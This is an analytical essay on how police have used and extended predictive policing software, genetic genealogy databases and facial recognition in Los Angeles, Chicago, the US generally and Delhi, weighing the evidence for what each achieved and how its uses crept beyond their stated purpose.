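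*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of this algorithm in three LAPD divisions over 510 days. Each day, the software and a human analyst separately picked 20 squares for each shift, each square 150 metres on a side. A random draw decided which map officers received, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. They were told to spend any free time during their shifts in the squares.

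The software predicted where crimes would occur more accurately than the analysts did. In Southwest Division, its squares contained 4.7 per cent of the target crimes (burglary, car theft and theft from cars), compared with 2.1 per cent for the analyst's. Each map was scored on days when officers were not using it. In two districts of Kent, England, where police acted on neither map, the figures were 9.8 per cent for the software and 6.8 per cent for the analysts in one, and 6.8 and 4.0 per cent in the other.

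PredPol was attractive because of the claim that patrols following its maps cut crime by 7.4 per cent. Mohler and colleagues derived this figure by estimating how daily crime varied with the minutes officers spent in the squares, not by comparing software days with analyst days. They found about one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes of patrol on software days. Given the standard error they report, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 per cent. The estimated effect on analyst days was less than half as large and could have been zero, but the difference between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, so the trial did not establish that the software's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' did.

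The random draw determined which map officers used each day, but not how long they spent in the marked squares. Officers visited the squares when they had no calls to answer, which probably happened more on quiet days, when there is less crime anyway. The randomised comparison shows very little difference. Foothill Division recorded 346 target crimes on its 62 software days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 a day.

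Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol and three more sat on its board of advisers, as the paper disclosed. The seven authors projected savings of $17 million a year if all of Los Angeles used the system. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, which grades policing studies, rates the trial "very rigorous" and the practice "effective" in *Micro Places*. The trial was a more careful test than most police technology gets. It provided good evidence that the software could forecast crime, which readers could easily mistake for proof that it reduced crime.

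### How the Los Angeles programmes spread and ended

By 2019 PredPol was available throughout the LAPD, but only for vehicle crime. A second programme, Operation LASER, had spread alongside it. LASER marked out zones with a history of gun crime and kept lists of "chronic offenders". It began in Newton Division in 2011, and the department's research partner reported that homicides there fell by 56 per cent in a year, from 36 to 16. A fall of that size is unlikely to be chance, and violent crime did not fall significantly in the 18 divisions used for comparison, but the result covers only one division in one year. That result and a rise in violence elsewhere both contributed to LASER's expansion, which began in 2015 and reached 16 of the department's 21 divisions in stages.

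After campaigners protested, the civilian commission that oversees the LAPD asked its inspector general to look into the programmes. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) reported no evaluation of LASER outside Newton. In 2018 violent crime fell by 5 per cent inside LASER zones and 4 per cent outside them. Up to a third of the police time logged in the zones came from cars parked at police stations inside them.

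The records for PredPol were also unreliable. One system recorded 3,877 hours spent by Devonshire Division in PredPol squares during 2018, and another recorded 901. In January 2019 officers made 24,247 visits to the squares, and 74 per cent of these lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The inspector general declined to draw conclusions about PredPol's effect on crime.

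LASER was also used beyond the violent and gun crime it was meant for. Three of the eight divisions that inspectors visited had listed people arrested only for property crimes. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points under the scoring system that was supposed to select them. Each division had adapted the programme for itself, without a decision from headquarters.

The department suspended the offender lists in August 2018 and ended the LASER zones in April 2019, a month after the review. It had called such tools objective and critical to public safety, according to Courthouse News, but in April 2020 it dropped PredPol with immediate effect. A memo quoted by BuzzFeed News attributed the decision to the pandemic's effect on the city's finances. *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (The Next Web, 2020) reported that Chief Michel Moore cited projected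 costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The company had been supplying the software free, so the saving was presumably on a future contract. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited the group's campaign instead. The budget freeze explains the date, but the campaign and the lack of any demonstrable result probably both helped persuade the department that PredPol was expendable.

### Fewer than 100 hits in Plainfield

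PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of the company's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the city's crime reports. Fewer than 100, or under half a per cent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the right place during the right shift. The rate for burglary forecasts was 0.1 per cent.

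The accuracy of a forecast cannot be scored once officers act on it, because if no crime follows, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) therefore examines Plainfield, the only place that supplied enough patrol data to exclude the squares officers had visited. Officers had visited 129 squares, and police said even those visits were coincidences.

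Plainfield's half a per cent and Southwest Division's 4.7 per cent measure different things. The Los Angeles figure is the share of crimes that fell inside a forecast square, while the Plainfield figure is the share of forecast squares that had a crime. Calculated the Plainfield way, the Los Angeles result was 46 crimes in roughly 4,700 squares, or about 1 per cent. Burglaries are rare, so almost any square picked for a single shift will have none. Plainfield's rate was still lower, partly because the software issued about 80 forecasts a day for a city that never reported more than 22 crimes of all types in a day. The Plainfield test did not compare the forecasts with an analyst's or with a random map, so it cannot show whether they were worse than either alternative.

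The more damaging finding is that the department had seldom used the software, "if at all", according to Captain David Guarino, although it had paid $20,500 for the first year and agreed to pay $15,500 for a second. Geolitica's website meanwhile publicised a success in a testimonial from a retired Plainfield sergeant, who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location. Guarino did not know of the incident. The Markup asked the 37 other departments in its earlier investigation to name any arrest that had resulted directly from a forecast, and none could.

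Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol-planning product, but said it had not bought the crime-prediction code.

### Chicago's list

In March 2013, the Chicago police put 426 people on the first Strategic Subject List and left district commanders to decide what to do about them. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had estimated each person's risk of being murdered by counting how often that person had been arrested with someone who was later murdered, and how often with an associate of such a person.

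*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of this pilot by the research organisation RAND, compared the 426 with unlisted people who had similar scores and arrest histories, weighting the comparison group to match the listed group closely. Listed people were no less likely to be shot or murdered over the following year. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, though this rests on only 9 arrests in the listed group and 5 in the comparison group. Police told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting, so within a year a list of likely victims was being used to find people to investigate.

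After Chicago introduced the list, there were about four fewer murders a month than the earlier trend predicted. Saunders and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the list had started in each of the preceding six months, and found a fall at least as large every time. Murders were already declining before the list was introduced. If the police department had published only the first calculation, it could have credited the list with a decline it did not cause.

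The forecasts were also poor at identifying who would be murdered. Listed people were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average resident, but 99.3 per cent of them were not murdered that year, and only 3 of the city's 405 victims were on the list. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology said that later versions did much better, with 29 per cent of the top 400 involved in gun violence within 18 months.

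When RAND's results came out, the police replied that they were already using version 5. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the list had grown by July 2018 to 399,412 people, everyone arrested at least once in a four-year period, whether or not for violence. A driver arrested for speeding could have a score, but someone who had been shot and never arrested could not.

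The scores also reached new users. A programme with county prosecutors to lock up repeat offenders could use them as a criterion. From March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. The sheriff's office obtained access, and some scores reached prosecutors and the mayor's office, although senior police staff told inspectors that no outside agency had any. People warned under a scheme meant to offer them help could face harsher charges if they were arrested again. The scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019. One district commander thought that about 95 per cent of those scored were gang members or associates, but 16.3 per cent were confirmed as members in the police database.

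This closely fits Koops's definition of function creep. A small scheme for people in danger became a general rating of people with an arrest record, through steps that no legislature voted on and some of the officials in charge did not know about. The scheme continued for three years after RAND reported poor results, and ended on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. The police had not planned how to pay for it after the grant and had not obtained a copy of the algorithm.

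### When patrols make the data

Forecasts can also mislead by feeding on themselves. Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, each have 100 offences a month. Residents report 40 in each. Each patrol car records 2 more that nobody reported, and the police have ten cars. One month they happen to send six to North and four to South, so their records show 52 offences in North and 48 in South. What follows depends on how they use those records:

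- If they divide the cars in proportion to recorded crime, North gets 5.2 cars the next month and 5.04 the month after. The accident fades.
- If they send every car to the neighbourhood at the top of the ranking, North gets all ten. It then records 60 offences a month to South's 40, and keeps the top place for good, though the two are equally criminal.
- If the offence is one that residents hardly ever report, such as drug possession, the records hold only what patrols found, 12 and 8. Even proportional division then sends six cars and four every month, and the data never correct the mistake.

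In 2016 the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug arrests in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents', although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

In Los Angeles, PredPol forecast burglaries and vehicle crime, not drug crime. Victims usually report these crimes, so the feedback loop should have been weaker, and a follow-up study of the trial found no significant change in the share of arrests that involved minorities. Bias can still enter through the reports. An investigation introduced by The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) found that PredPol's forecasts fell disproportionately on poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 cities. Some of that gap may reflect real differences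 in crime, and some may arise because Black, Latino and poorer victims are more likely to report it.

The feedback loop was clearest in Los Angeles's person-based programme, LASER. It gave someone 5 points for gang membership, 5 for being on parole or probation, and 1 for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Its bulletins also gave officers a list of people to seek out, so contacts prompted by the list could raise a person's score. Five contacts earned as many points as an arrest for a violent crime. The department said that only contacts connected with guns were supposed to count, but no document provided to the Los Angeles inspector general contained that definition.

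### What targeted patrols can do

Sending police to the right places can still be useful, because crime is concentrated on few streets and many experiments find that patrols there reduce it. In Philadelphia, officers on foot patrolled 60 crime hot spots for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those areas had 23 per cent fewer crimes than comparable ones. Analysts had chosen the spots from three years of crime counts, without a forecasting algorithm. In a later Philadelphia experiment that used forecasts, Ratcliffe (2020) found less property crime where marked cars patrolled the predicted squares, though the squares were so small that the experiment had little statistical power.

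The software therefore contributes only what it adds to a map of past crime. In the Los Angeles trial it beat maps of the last three and seven days by a wide margin, but Mohler and colleagues did not compare it with a map of the past year. That would have been a harder test, because the software mostly chose persistent trouble spots, with 97 per cent of its squares reappearing the next day. In Elgin, Illinois, officers told their chief that the forecasts resembled what they would have guessed. A department with no analyst might gain more from the software than one with a good analyst, but a department whose officers have no spare time will gain nothing from the software or an analyst.

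Forecasts can also lead to responses other than patrols. Newark, New Jersey, used a method that relates crime to land use and found that many assaults happened in vacant lots. Community groups turned some of the lots into well-lit green spaces, and a housing organisation used the data to choose sites for affordable homes.

### Forecasting returns

By 2025 governments were investing in crime forecasting again. In July 2024 Argentina's security ministry set up an AI unit whose tasks included predicting crimes from historical data. In August 2025 the British government announced an initial £4 million for a map of England and Wales that would predict where knife crime and other offences were likely. The map was meant to be working by 2030.

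Many British police forces had never stopped using predictive systems. In *Automated Racism* (February 2025), Amnesty International counted at least 33 that had used them, 32 to forecast where crime would happen and 11 to assess individuals. Amnesty argued that racial bias in the underlying records, including those of stop and search, carries over into the forecasts, and called for a ban. Two months later the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was studying whether data on offenders could predict who would commit murder. The ministry said the work was only research. Chicago's list also began as a research project, so the useful safeguard would be a rule about who may see the scores if the research succeeds.

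Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, so it would not have applied to PredPol.

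It is less clear whether the ban would have covered Chicago's list. A score computed automatically from someone's arrests looks like profiling, but a police force could argue that it did not rely "solely" on the score because commanders also used their own judgement. The list's first version predicted who would be murdered, and the ban does not mention victims. Officers still searched that version for suspects, so a ban that depends on what a score is meant to predict can miss how the police later use it.

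## Genetic genealogy after the Golden State Killer arrest

Genetic genealogy identifies people through relatives who have put their DNA on family-history websites. Unlike crime forecasting, it led to a famous arrest almost from the start. On 24 April 2018 police in California arrested Joseph DeAngelo, a 72-year-old former police officer, as the Golden State Killer, who had committed at least 12 murders and 45 rapes between 1976 and 1986. DeAngelo pleaded guilty in 2020 and is serving life without parole. By the summer of 2018 investigators had used the method to find suspects in at least four other old murder cases and a recent rape, and one firm, Parabon NanoLabs, had uploaded more than 140 crime-scene profiles.

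### From a distant cousin to a suspect

American police usually compare crime-scene DNA with CODIS, a network of profiles that the FBI runs, mostly from people whom police have arrested or courts have convicted. A CODIS profile covers about 20 short markers, which is enough to recognise a person but not to find a distant cousin. Genealogy sites compare several hundred thousand single-letter differences across the whole genome. An investigation that uses them has five steps:

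1. A laboratory reads those differences in the crime-scene sample and produces a file like the one a customer of a home DNA test can download.
2. Investigators upload the file to a genealogy site, which lists users who share long stretches of DNA with the sample.
3. Genealogists build the matching users' family trees back to common ancestors, then forward again to living descendants.
4. Detectives pick out descendants of the right sex and age who could have been in the right place.
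5. Officers collect something a suspect has thrown away, such as a cup, and compare its DNA directly with the crime-scene sample using the standard police test.

The amount of shared DNA shows roughly how close a relative is. Geneticists measure it in centimorgans (cM), and a person has about 7,000 cM across both copies of each chromosome. Parents pass on half their DNA, so nth cousins, who have two ancestors in common, share on average a fraction (1/2)^(2n+1) of it. That gives about 875 cM for first cousins, 219 for second cousins and 55 for third cousins. But second cousins can share anywhere from 41 to 592 cM (Glynn 2022, *Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One*), so genealogists also need birth records and obituaries to work out where someone belongs in a family.

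In DeAngelo's case, investigators submitted the DNA under a fake name to GEDmatch, a free site that a few hobbyists ran for people who had tested with different companies. Neither the operators nor the users knew. In 2018, the public had only part of this story. The Intercept's *Police Are Getting DNA Data From People Who Think They Opted Out* (2023) cites a later *Los Angeles Times* report that the break came from MyHeritage, a commercial site. The genealogist Barbara Rae-Venter had uploaded the DNA there without telling the company, with the approval of Steve Kramer, an FBI lawyer.

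Ordinary detective work had failed for decades, so police probably would not have caught DeAngelo soon without genetic genealogy. The final DNA comparison also meant that the case against him did not depend on the family tree being right. The arrest is therefore unusually good evidence that a disputed tool made a difference, but it could not show how often the method points to the wrong person. Earlier in the hunt, investigators had focused on an elderly man in an Oregon nursing home whose daughter had uploaded her DNA to another site, but they later cleared him.

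### How many people it reaches, and what the public accepts

In a *Science* paper in October 2018, Yaniv Erlich, then chief science officer of MyHeritage, and colleagues used 1.28 million profiles to estimate that about 60 per cent of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Such a match leaves about 850 candidates. Knowing the person's sex, their age to within five years and where they lived to within 100 miles cuts the list to 16 or 17.

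Erlich and colleagues also estimated that a database covering only 2 per cent of a population would give nearly everyone in that population a third-cousin match, because people have so many third cousins. Suppose someone has 200, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being in the database. The chance that none of them is there is 0.98 to the power of 200, or just under 2 per cent. People who have never taken a DNA test are therefore almost as easy to find as people who have, and they cannot keep their cousins out of the database.

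A few weeks after the arrest, Guerrini, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 1,587 Americans online for *Should police have access to genetic genealogy databases* (2018). Eighty per cent supported police access to catch violent criminals, and 39 per cent supported it to catch non-violent ones. Respondents were younger than the general population, and 59 per cent said that they or a relative had been a victim of crime. Nobody had asked the same questions before the arrest, so the survey can't show whether DeAngelo's capture raised support.

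People still distinguish between violent and other crimes. For *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs*, Tjader, Smith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,123 adults from a nationally representative panel. They found that 88 per cent would accept the method at least rarely and 5 per cent would never accept it. Respondents also chose repeatedly between pairs of hypothetical programmes. They preferred programmes limited to violent crime over programmes for any crime, and disliked police using the method on new cases before trying anything else. But the two features that affected their choices most were the privacy of relatives who had never joined a site and the number of extra cases solved. They particularly disliked police collecting relatives' DNA in secret. The privacy of the sites' own customers hardly affected their choices.

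### One exception at GEDmatch

According to the blog post *Updates to terms of service and privacy* (2018), GEDmatch changed its terms in May 2018 so that police could upload DNA to identify the perpetrator of a violent crime or a dead person's remains, and users had to accept the new terms or leave. The site defined violent crime as homicide or sexual assault. This was in effect a private form of purpose limitation, enforced only by the site's owners.

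The limit to murder and rape cases lasted less than a year. In November 2018 someone choked a 71-year-old woman unconscious as she practised the organ alone in a Utah church. Parabon turned the case down because it was neither a murder nor a rape. GEDmatch's co-founder, Curtis Rogers, then allowed the search without telling users. The search led to the great-uncle of a 17-year-old boy, whose DNA matched the attacker's, and police arrested the boy in April 2019. In a statement reproduced in The Legal Genealogist's *GEDmatch can no longer be trusted*, GEDmatch said police had made "a compelling argument" that the attacker could be a serious danger to the public.

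Genealogists protested, and on 18 May 2019 GEDmatch excluded every account from police searches unless its owner opted in. The change closed more than a million profiles to police, and just over 50,000 users had opted in when PBS's *Use of online DNA databases by law enforcement leads to backlash* reported on it. If a person has 200 third cousins among 330 million Americans, the chance that at least one of them is in the database is about 52 per cent with 1.2 million profiles and 3 per cent with 50,000. GEDmatch's users were not a random sample of Americans, so the true figures differ, but the new default clearly made a match much less likely.

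GEDmatch also widened its definition of violent crime the same day, a change that drew less attention. Science News' *Genealogy companies could struggle to keep clients' data from police* reported that the site had added robbery, aggravated assault and non-negligent manslaughter. Police could now search fewer people's DNA, but for more kinds of crime, probably including attacks like the one in Utah.

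The secret searches before the arrest were function creep by Koops's definition, because a site for finding relatives became a police tool and nobody told the relatives. The May 2019 change was an open decision, but the website's owners made it, not a legislature.

The new opt-in rule did not keep police out for long. In July 2019 a Florida judge signed a warrant that let an Orlando detective, who was looking for a serial rapist, search all of GEDmatch, including users who had not opted in. The site complied within a day. When the *New York Times* reported this in November, lawyers warned that police might try the same with Ancestry and 23andMe, which are many times larger.

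There were also ways around the rule that did not require a judge's approval. The Intercept found that several prominent genealogists knew how to adjust GEDmatch's search fields to show profiles that had opted out. At a training session in 2023, the genealogist Cairenn Binder, playing a witness in a mock cross-examination, admitted she had done this up to a dozen times. In July 2020 a hacker briefly opted in all 1.45 million profiles, although only 280,000 users had chosen to be searchable. Six months later GEDmatch opted everyone in to searches to identify human remains.

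### The federal policy and the Idaho murders

The Department of Justice's (2019) interim policy on genetic genealogy took effect on 1 November 2019 and reserved the method mainly for unsolved violent crimes and the remains of suspected homicide victims. Investigators had to search CODIS and pursue reasonable leads first, and could use only sites that explicitly told users that police might search them. But the policy was internal guidance and placed no legal limits on "otherwise lawful" techniques.

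The FBI tested this in its best-known case since DeAngelo's. On 13 November 2022 an intruder stabbed four University of Idaho students to death and left a knife sheath with a man's DNA on it. CODIS had no match. Nine days later the state police gave the sample to Othram, a Texas laboratory, which searched the two databases open to police, FamilyTreeDNA and GEDmatch Pro. The closest match shared 70.7 centimorgans of DNA with the sample, typical of third cousins. Othram hoped to get a sample from one of four brothers on the family tree, but he refused.

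The FBI took over on 10 December. It made a more detailed profile and uploaded it to MyHeritage and to the full version of GEDmatch, neither of which allowed such police searches. According to a defence expert, investigators found a relative who shared 250 centimorgans of DNA, about as much as a second cousin. On 19 December the FBI gave Idaho police the name of Bryan Kohberger, a doctoral student in criminology. Officers searched rubbish from the Kohberger family home and found DNA from the father of the man whose DNA was on the sheath. After Kohberger's arrest, his own DNA matched the DNA on the sheath.

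The searches' contribution is harder to judge than in DeAngelo's case. Prosecutors said they first learned of Kohberger through genealogy, and the defence expert, Leah Larkin, concluded that the FBI would not have found him so quickly if it had followed the rules. But police were already looking for a white Hyundai Elantra, and a campus officer had noted Kohberger's on 29 November. Detectives might have identified him through the car, though perhaps much later.

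Kohberger's lawyers asked the court to exclude the evidence because police had no warrant. Judge Steven Hippler refused in February 2025. The ruling by Idaho's Fourth Judicial District Court (2025), *Order on Defendant's Motion to Suppress*, gave several reasons:

- Kohberger had claimed no knowledge of the sheath, and so had abandoned any privacy interest in the DNA on it.
- Even without that, nobody can reasonably expect privacy in DNA left at a crime scene when police use it only to identify someone.
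- Kohberger had no privacy right in relatives' DNA, which the relatives had themselves shared with hundreds of thousands of other people.
- Breaking a website's terms might let the company or its users sue the FBI, but did not violate the Constitution. Nor did breaking the department's own policy.

Hippler added that any limits short of a constitutional ban were for the legislature to set. Prosecutors then asked the judge to keep the jury from hearing that the FBI had broken its policy, arguing that this had no bearing on guilt. Kohberger pleaded guilty that July and waived the right to appeal, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

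Erin Murphy, a law professor at New York University, thought the FBI's conduct taught police that "the rules have no meaning". Kramer, who had approved the MyHeritage search for DeAngelo, defended the FBI in The Star's *To identify suspect in Idaho killings, FBI used restricted consumer DNA data* (2025). He argued that the policy was a framework for typical cases, and that finding one suspect through DNA spares the many innocent Elantra owners whom detectives would otherwise investigate. This is a good reason to use genetic genealogy in a quadruple murder, but it doesn't explain why the FBI could not have asked a judge first, as the Orlando detective had.

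There were other breaches besides the one in Idaho. The Intercept reported that the FBI and a California cold-case team had identified a 1996 murder victim through MyHeritage. It also reported that a US marshal had used genealogy to solve an old prison break in Nebraska, which was not one of the violent crimes the policy covered.

### Maryland's law, and how it has worked

In May 2021 Maryland enacted the world's first comprehensive law on these searches, according to *Regulating forensic genetic genealogy* (Ram, Murphy and Suter, 2021). *Senate Bill 187* (Maryland General Assembly, 2021) requires police to get a judge's authorisation and limits the searches to murder, rape, felony sexual offences and acts that present a substantial and continuing threat to public safety or national security. Police must first have tried CODIS without success and, unless there is a continuing threat, reasonable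 leads as well. They may use only sites that warn their users and obtain their consent. They may not secretly take DNA from a relative who has refused to give it, as the brother did in Idaho, and people whose data they misuse can sue for at least $5,000.

The legislature provided no money for the law. In March 2022 a state health official wrote that the office responsible had received no staff or funding and could not carry out the law, as WMAR-2 News' *Maryland Quietly Shelves Parts Of Genealogy Privacy Law* (2022) reported. Rules for licensing laboratories and genealogists were due that October, but they were still drafts at the end of 2025 because the board that had to consider them had no budget.

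The law's reporting duty has worked better, producing an official count that includes failed searches, which is rare for a police technology. Judges granted all 17 requests that prosecutors made in 2024, according to the Maryland Governor's Office of Crime Prevention and Policy's *Forensic Genetic Genealogical DNA Analysis and Search (FGGS) 2024 Report* (2025). In 2025 they granted all 15. The two years' searches identified ten suspects, and by the time of each report police had arrested one and expected to arrest three more. Neither report recorded a conviction, though these cases take years and some searches sought to identify victims.

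The office's 2025 report (2026) also contains signs of widening use. One request concerned the distribution of controlled drugs, which could qualify only as a continuing threat to public safety. In eight of the 15 cases, police turned to genealogy without first pursuing reasonable leads. Some of those eight may have met the exception for continuing threats, but judges approved all of them, so the requirement to pursue other leads first is a weak last-resort rule.

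### The victims' case for wider use

Tjader and colleagues report that by 2025 investigators had publicly credited genetic genealogy with solving more than 1,600 cases worldwide, including both crimes and unidentified remains. Many of the victims' families had waited decades. Two weeks before DeAngelo's arrest, volunteers had helped identify Marcia King, a young woman found dead beside an Ohio road in 1981. The DNA Doe Project's *Message about the Recent Changes at GEDmatch* warned in 2019 that the opt-in rule would make identifying remains harder, even though this work has little to do with the fears about police that prompted the rule.

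The method can also help exonerate innocent people. Christopher Tapp spent 20 years in prison for the 1996 murder of Angie Dodge in Idaho. Genealogists later identified another man, who confessed, and a judge cleared Tapp in 2019. Earlier in the same case, a partial match in a genealogy database led police to suspect a New Orleans film-maker in 2014, until a DNA test ruled him out.

Genealogy could still solve many more cases. About 200,000 unsolved American cases include a sexual assault kit, and Tjader and colleagues cite estimates that 25 to 50 per cent of kits contain usable DNA and that 40 to 50 per cent of the tested samples match no known offender. Together, these figures give 20,000 to 50,000 cases that genealogy might help with. Some of those attackers will have attacked again, so delays in identifying them also harm people.

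Police have also begun to use genetic genealogy earlier in investigations. In February 2026, a sheriff's department said it was looking into the technique less than three weeks after Nancy Guthrie, the mother of a television presenter, disappeared from a home near Tucson, according to Fortune's *Desperate federal investigators weigh using DNA genealogy websites for Nancy Guthrie case* (2026). When a missing person may still be alive, it makes little sense to try every other lead first.

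Police can do all of this while respecting users' choices and seeking judges' approval. Maryland's judges approved every request over two years, and took no more than a week to approve those made in 2025. Money is probably a bigger obstacle. Maryland agencies paid outside laboratories an average of about $9,800 per case in the 11 cases from 2025 for which they reported a cost. At that price, working through the national backlog would cost roughly $200 million to $500 million.

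## Delhi: facial recognition from missing children to riot suspects

A court ordered Delhi police to use facial recognition only to find missing children. The police told the court that it hardly worked, but then found new uses for it. By contrast, police took up genetic genealogy after it had helped to catch a killer.

### The trial of April 2018

According to Marda (2020), in *View*, the Delhi High Court directed the police in January 2018 to look for missing children with facial recognition, in a case called *Sadhan Haldar v NCT of Delhi*. A campaign group put the number of missing children in India at almost 200,000 and the number living in care institutions at about 90,000. Facial recognition was worth trying because nobody could compare that many photographs by hand.

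The trial began on 6 April. Identity Week reported that within four days the software had recognised 2,930 of about 45,000 children as missing. The figure came from an affidavit by the Ministry of Women and Child Development.

Later that year the police told the court that the software's accuracy was 2 per cent and "not good", as Tripathi and Jain report in *Delhi Police's use of facial recognition technology*. In January 2019 the judges remarked that the software "has not helped in cracking any case of missing children so far". More than 5,000 children had gone missing in Delhi over the previous three years. By August 2019 the software's accuracy was below 1 per cent, and the same ministry said the system could not reliably tell boys from girls.

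Both sets of figures could be accurate, because a match means only that the software rates two photographs as similar. Somebody then has to check the child's history and find the family. The 2 per cent is probably the share that proved right, though Panoptic's *Delhi Police*, a case study by the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, does not specify what it is a share of. If it is a share of the matches, the trial found about 59 children.

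A search on this scale can produce thousands of matches but identify hardly any missing children. Comparing each of the 45,000 children with photographs of all 200,000 missing ones would take 9 billion comparisons. If the software wrongly declared a match only once in every 3 million comparisons, it would still produce 3,000 wrong matches, even if none of the 45,000 children were missing.

### From missing children to protesters

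In December 2019 the police used the software on political opponents of the government. Parliament had just passed the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, which gives members of several religious minorities from Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Pakistan a faster route to citizenship but excludes Muslims. Large protests followed, and police filmed them. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi held a rally in Delhi on 22 December, a camera at the metal detectors recorded everyone who came in, and within five seconds the software compared each face with faces from the protest footage. The *Indian Express*, which broke the story, reported that police were looking for "habitual protesters" and "rowdy elements" who might shout slogans or raise banners.

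The government had not acknowledged this use before the newspaper's report, according to DW Akademie's *Indian protesters fear facial recognition* (2020). In January 2020 IFF asked the police, under India's Right to Information Act, what legal authority they had for the technology. In their reply of 20 February, the police cited the missing-children order and said they were using the software to match faces for investigations. They had taken no legal advice before buying it and had not assessed its effect on privacy.

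An order to look for lost children does not authorise a search for hecklers. Both Panoptic and Tripathi and Jain call the change function creep. It also meets Koops's stricter definition, because a court had set the system's purpose and the police changed it in kind without anyone announcing a decision. A success can't explain the change, since the software had failed at its original task. The Delhi riots can't explain it either, because they began three days after the police sent their reply, though officials may have regarded the protests themselves as a crisis. Marx's point about cost fits better, since the police already had the system and using it at a rally cost little more.

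### 1,922 identifications and 137 arrests

On 23 February 2020 violence broke out in north-east Delhi between supporters and opponents of the citizenship law. The violence killed at least 53 people, most of them Muslims, and injured more than 700.

On 11 March Amit Shah, the home minister, whose ministry oversees the Delhi police, told the lower house of Parliament that facial recognition had identified 1,100 people. The next day he told the upper house the number was more than 1,900. Biometric Update's *Minister says more than 1,900 Delhi rioters identified by facial biometrics* reported his assurance that police had searched photographs from driving licences and voter cards, not Aadhaar, the national biometric identity database.

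S. N. Shrivastava, then police commissioner, later gave a much smaller figure. According to Coda Story, he said that police had arrested 231 people on the basis of video and had identified 137 of them through facial recognition. Those 137 are 7 per cent of the 1,922 people Shah had counted, and about 5 per cent of the roughly 2,600 people police eventually arrested.

Shah was probably counting search results, since software can return 800 names in a day but detectives could hardly have confirmed that many identities. A search of voter card photos will nearly always return somebody who looks similar, because most adults have a card. Even a correct match shows only that a person was in the footage, and many of the people filmed lived on those streets.

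In 2022 the police gave a third figure, telling an applicant that they had used facial recognition in "over 750 cases" from the riots, nearly all of them. Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025), a joint investigation with the Indian news site The Wire, treats this as a claim to have solved 98.9 per cent of the cases. But police can run a search and learn nothing. By early 2024 they had filed charges in only 368 of the 694 cases the district force was handling.

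Nobody has published how many people police correctly identified through facial recognition but would not have found through witnesses, phone records or informers, so the tool's contribution remains unclear. Shrivastava also said officers had recognised many rioters by their clothes.

### Above and below 80 per cent

Facial recognition software gives each possible match a similarity score. In July 2022, after repeated refusals and an appeal by the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), the Delhi police disclosed that they treated every match above 80 per cent as positive. They gave no reason for choosing 80. The score is a number on the vendor's own scale, not the probability that the two faces belong to the same person. How often a match at a given score is correct depends on the photograph, the lighting and the size of the database.

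The police called a match below 80 per cent a "false positive", which normally means a match that has turned out to be wrong. But they kept these matches, subject to checking against other "corroborative evidence". A low score therefore ruled nobody out, and an investigator who already suspected someone could carry on. Tripathi and Jain worried that this would expose relatives and members of the same community, who often look alike, to suspicion.

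According to Deccan Herald, the police said they also carried out an "empirical investigation" of matches above 80 per cent before taking legal action. If they did so every time, the threshold mattered little. The riot cases are the best way to check whether they did.

### What happened in court

ThePrint's *4 yrs since Delhi riots* reported that by February 2024 courts had acquitted 183 people, convicted 47, and discharged 75 because there was too little evidence to hold a trial. About 15 per cent of the people whose cases had ended were convicted. The *Indian Express* later counted cases instead of people and found that 97 of the 116 with verdicts had ended in acquittal, as The Wire's *2020 Delhi Riots* reported in September 2025.

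The newspaper read 93 of the acquittal orders. In at least 17, the judges used words such as "fabricated" evidence or "fictitious" witnesses, and in two cases witnesses testified that police had dictated their statements. Judge Parveen Singh complained of "egregious padding of evidence" by an investigating officer. In an earlier case, a judge noted that several complainants claimed, about three years later, to have been too traumatised to give the right date of the incident. The judge suspected the officer of manipulating the evidence.

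According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, the acquittals raise serious questions about the reliability of facial recognition. But the police misconduct that judges described mostly concerned witnesses, statements and dates, and is not evidence that the software failed. Judge Vinod Yadav even criticised the police in 2021 for not using the "latest scientific methods".

Some cases did depend on identifying faces. In April 2026 Judge Singh acquitted ten men accused of looting and burning a shop. Prosecutors said the men could be recognised in a video of looting nearby, but the judge wrote that "despite my best efforts" the faces did not match any of the defendants, according to Rediff's *Delhi Riots* (2026). The video identification therefore failed, whatever had first led police to the men.

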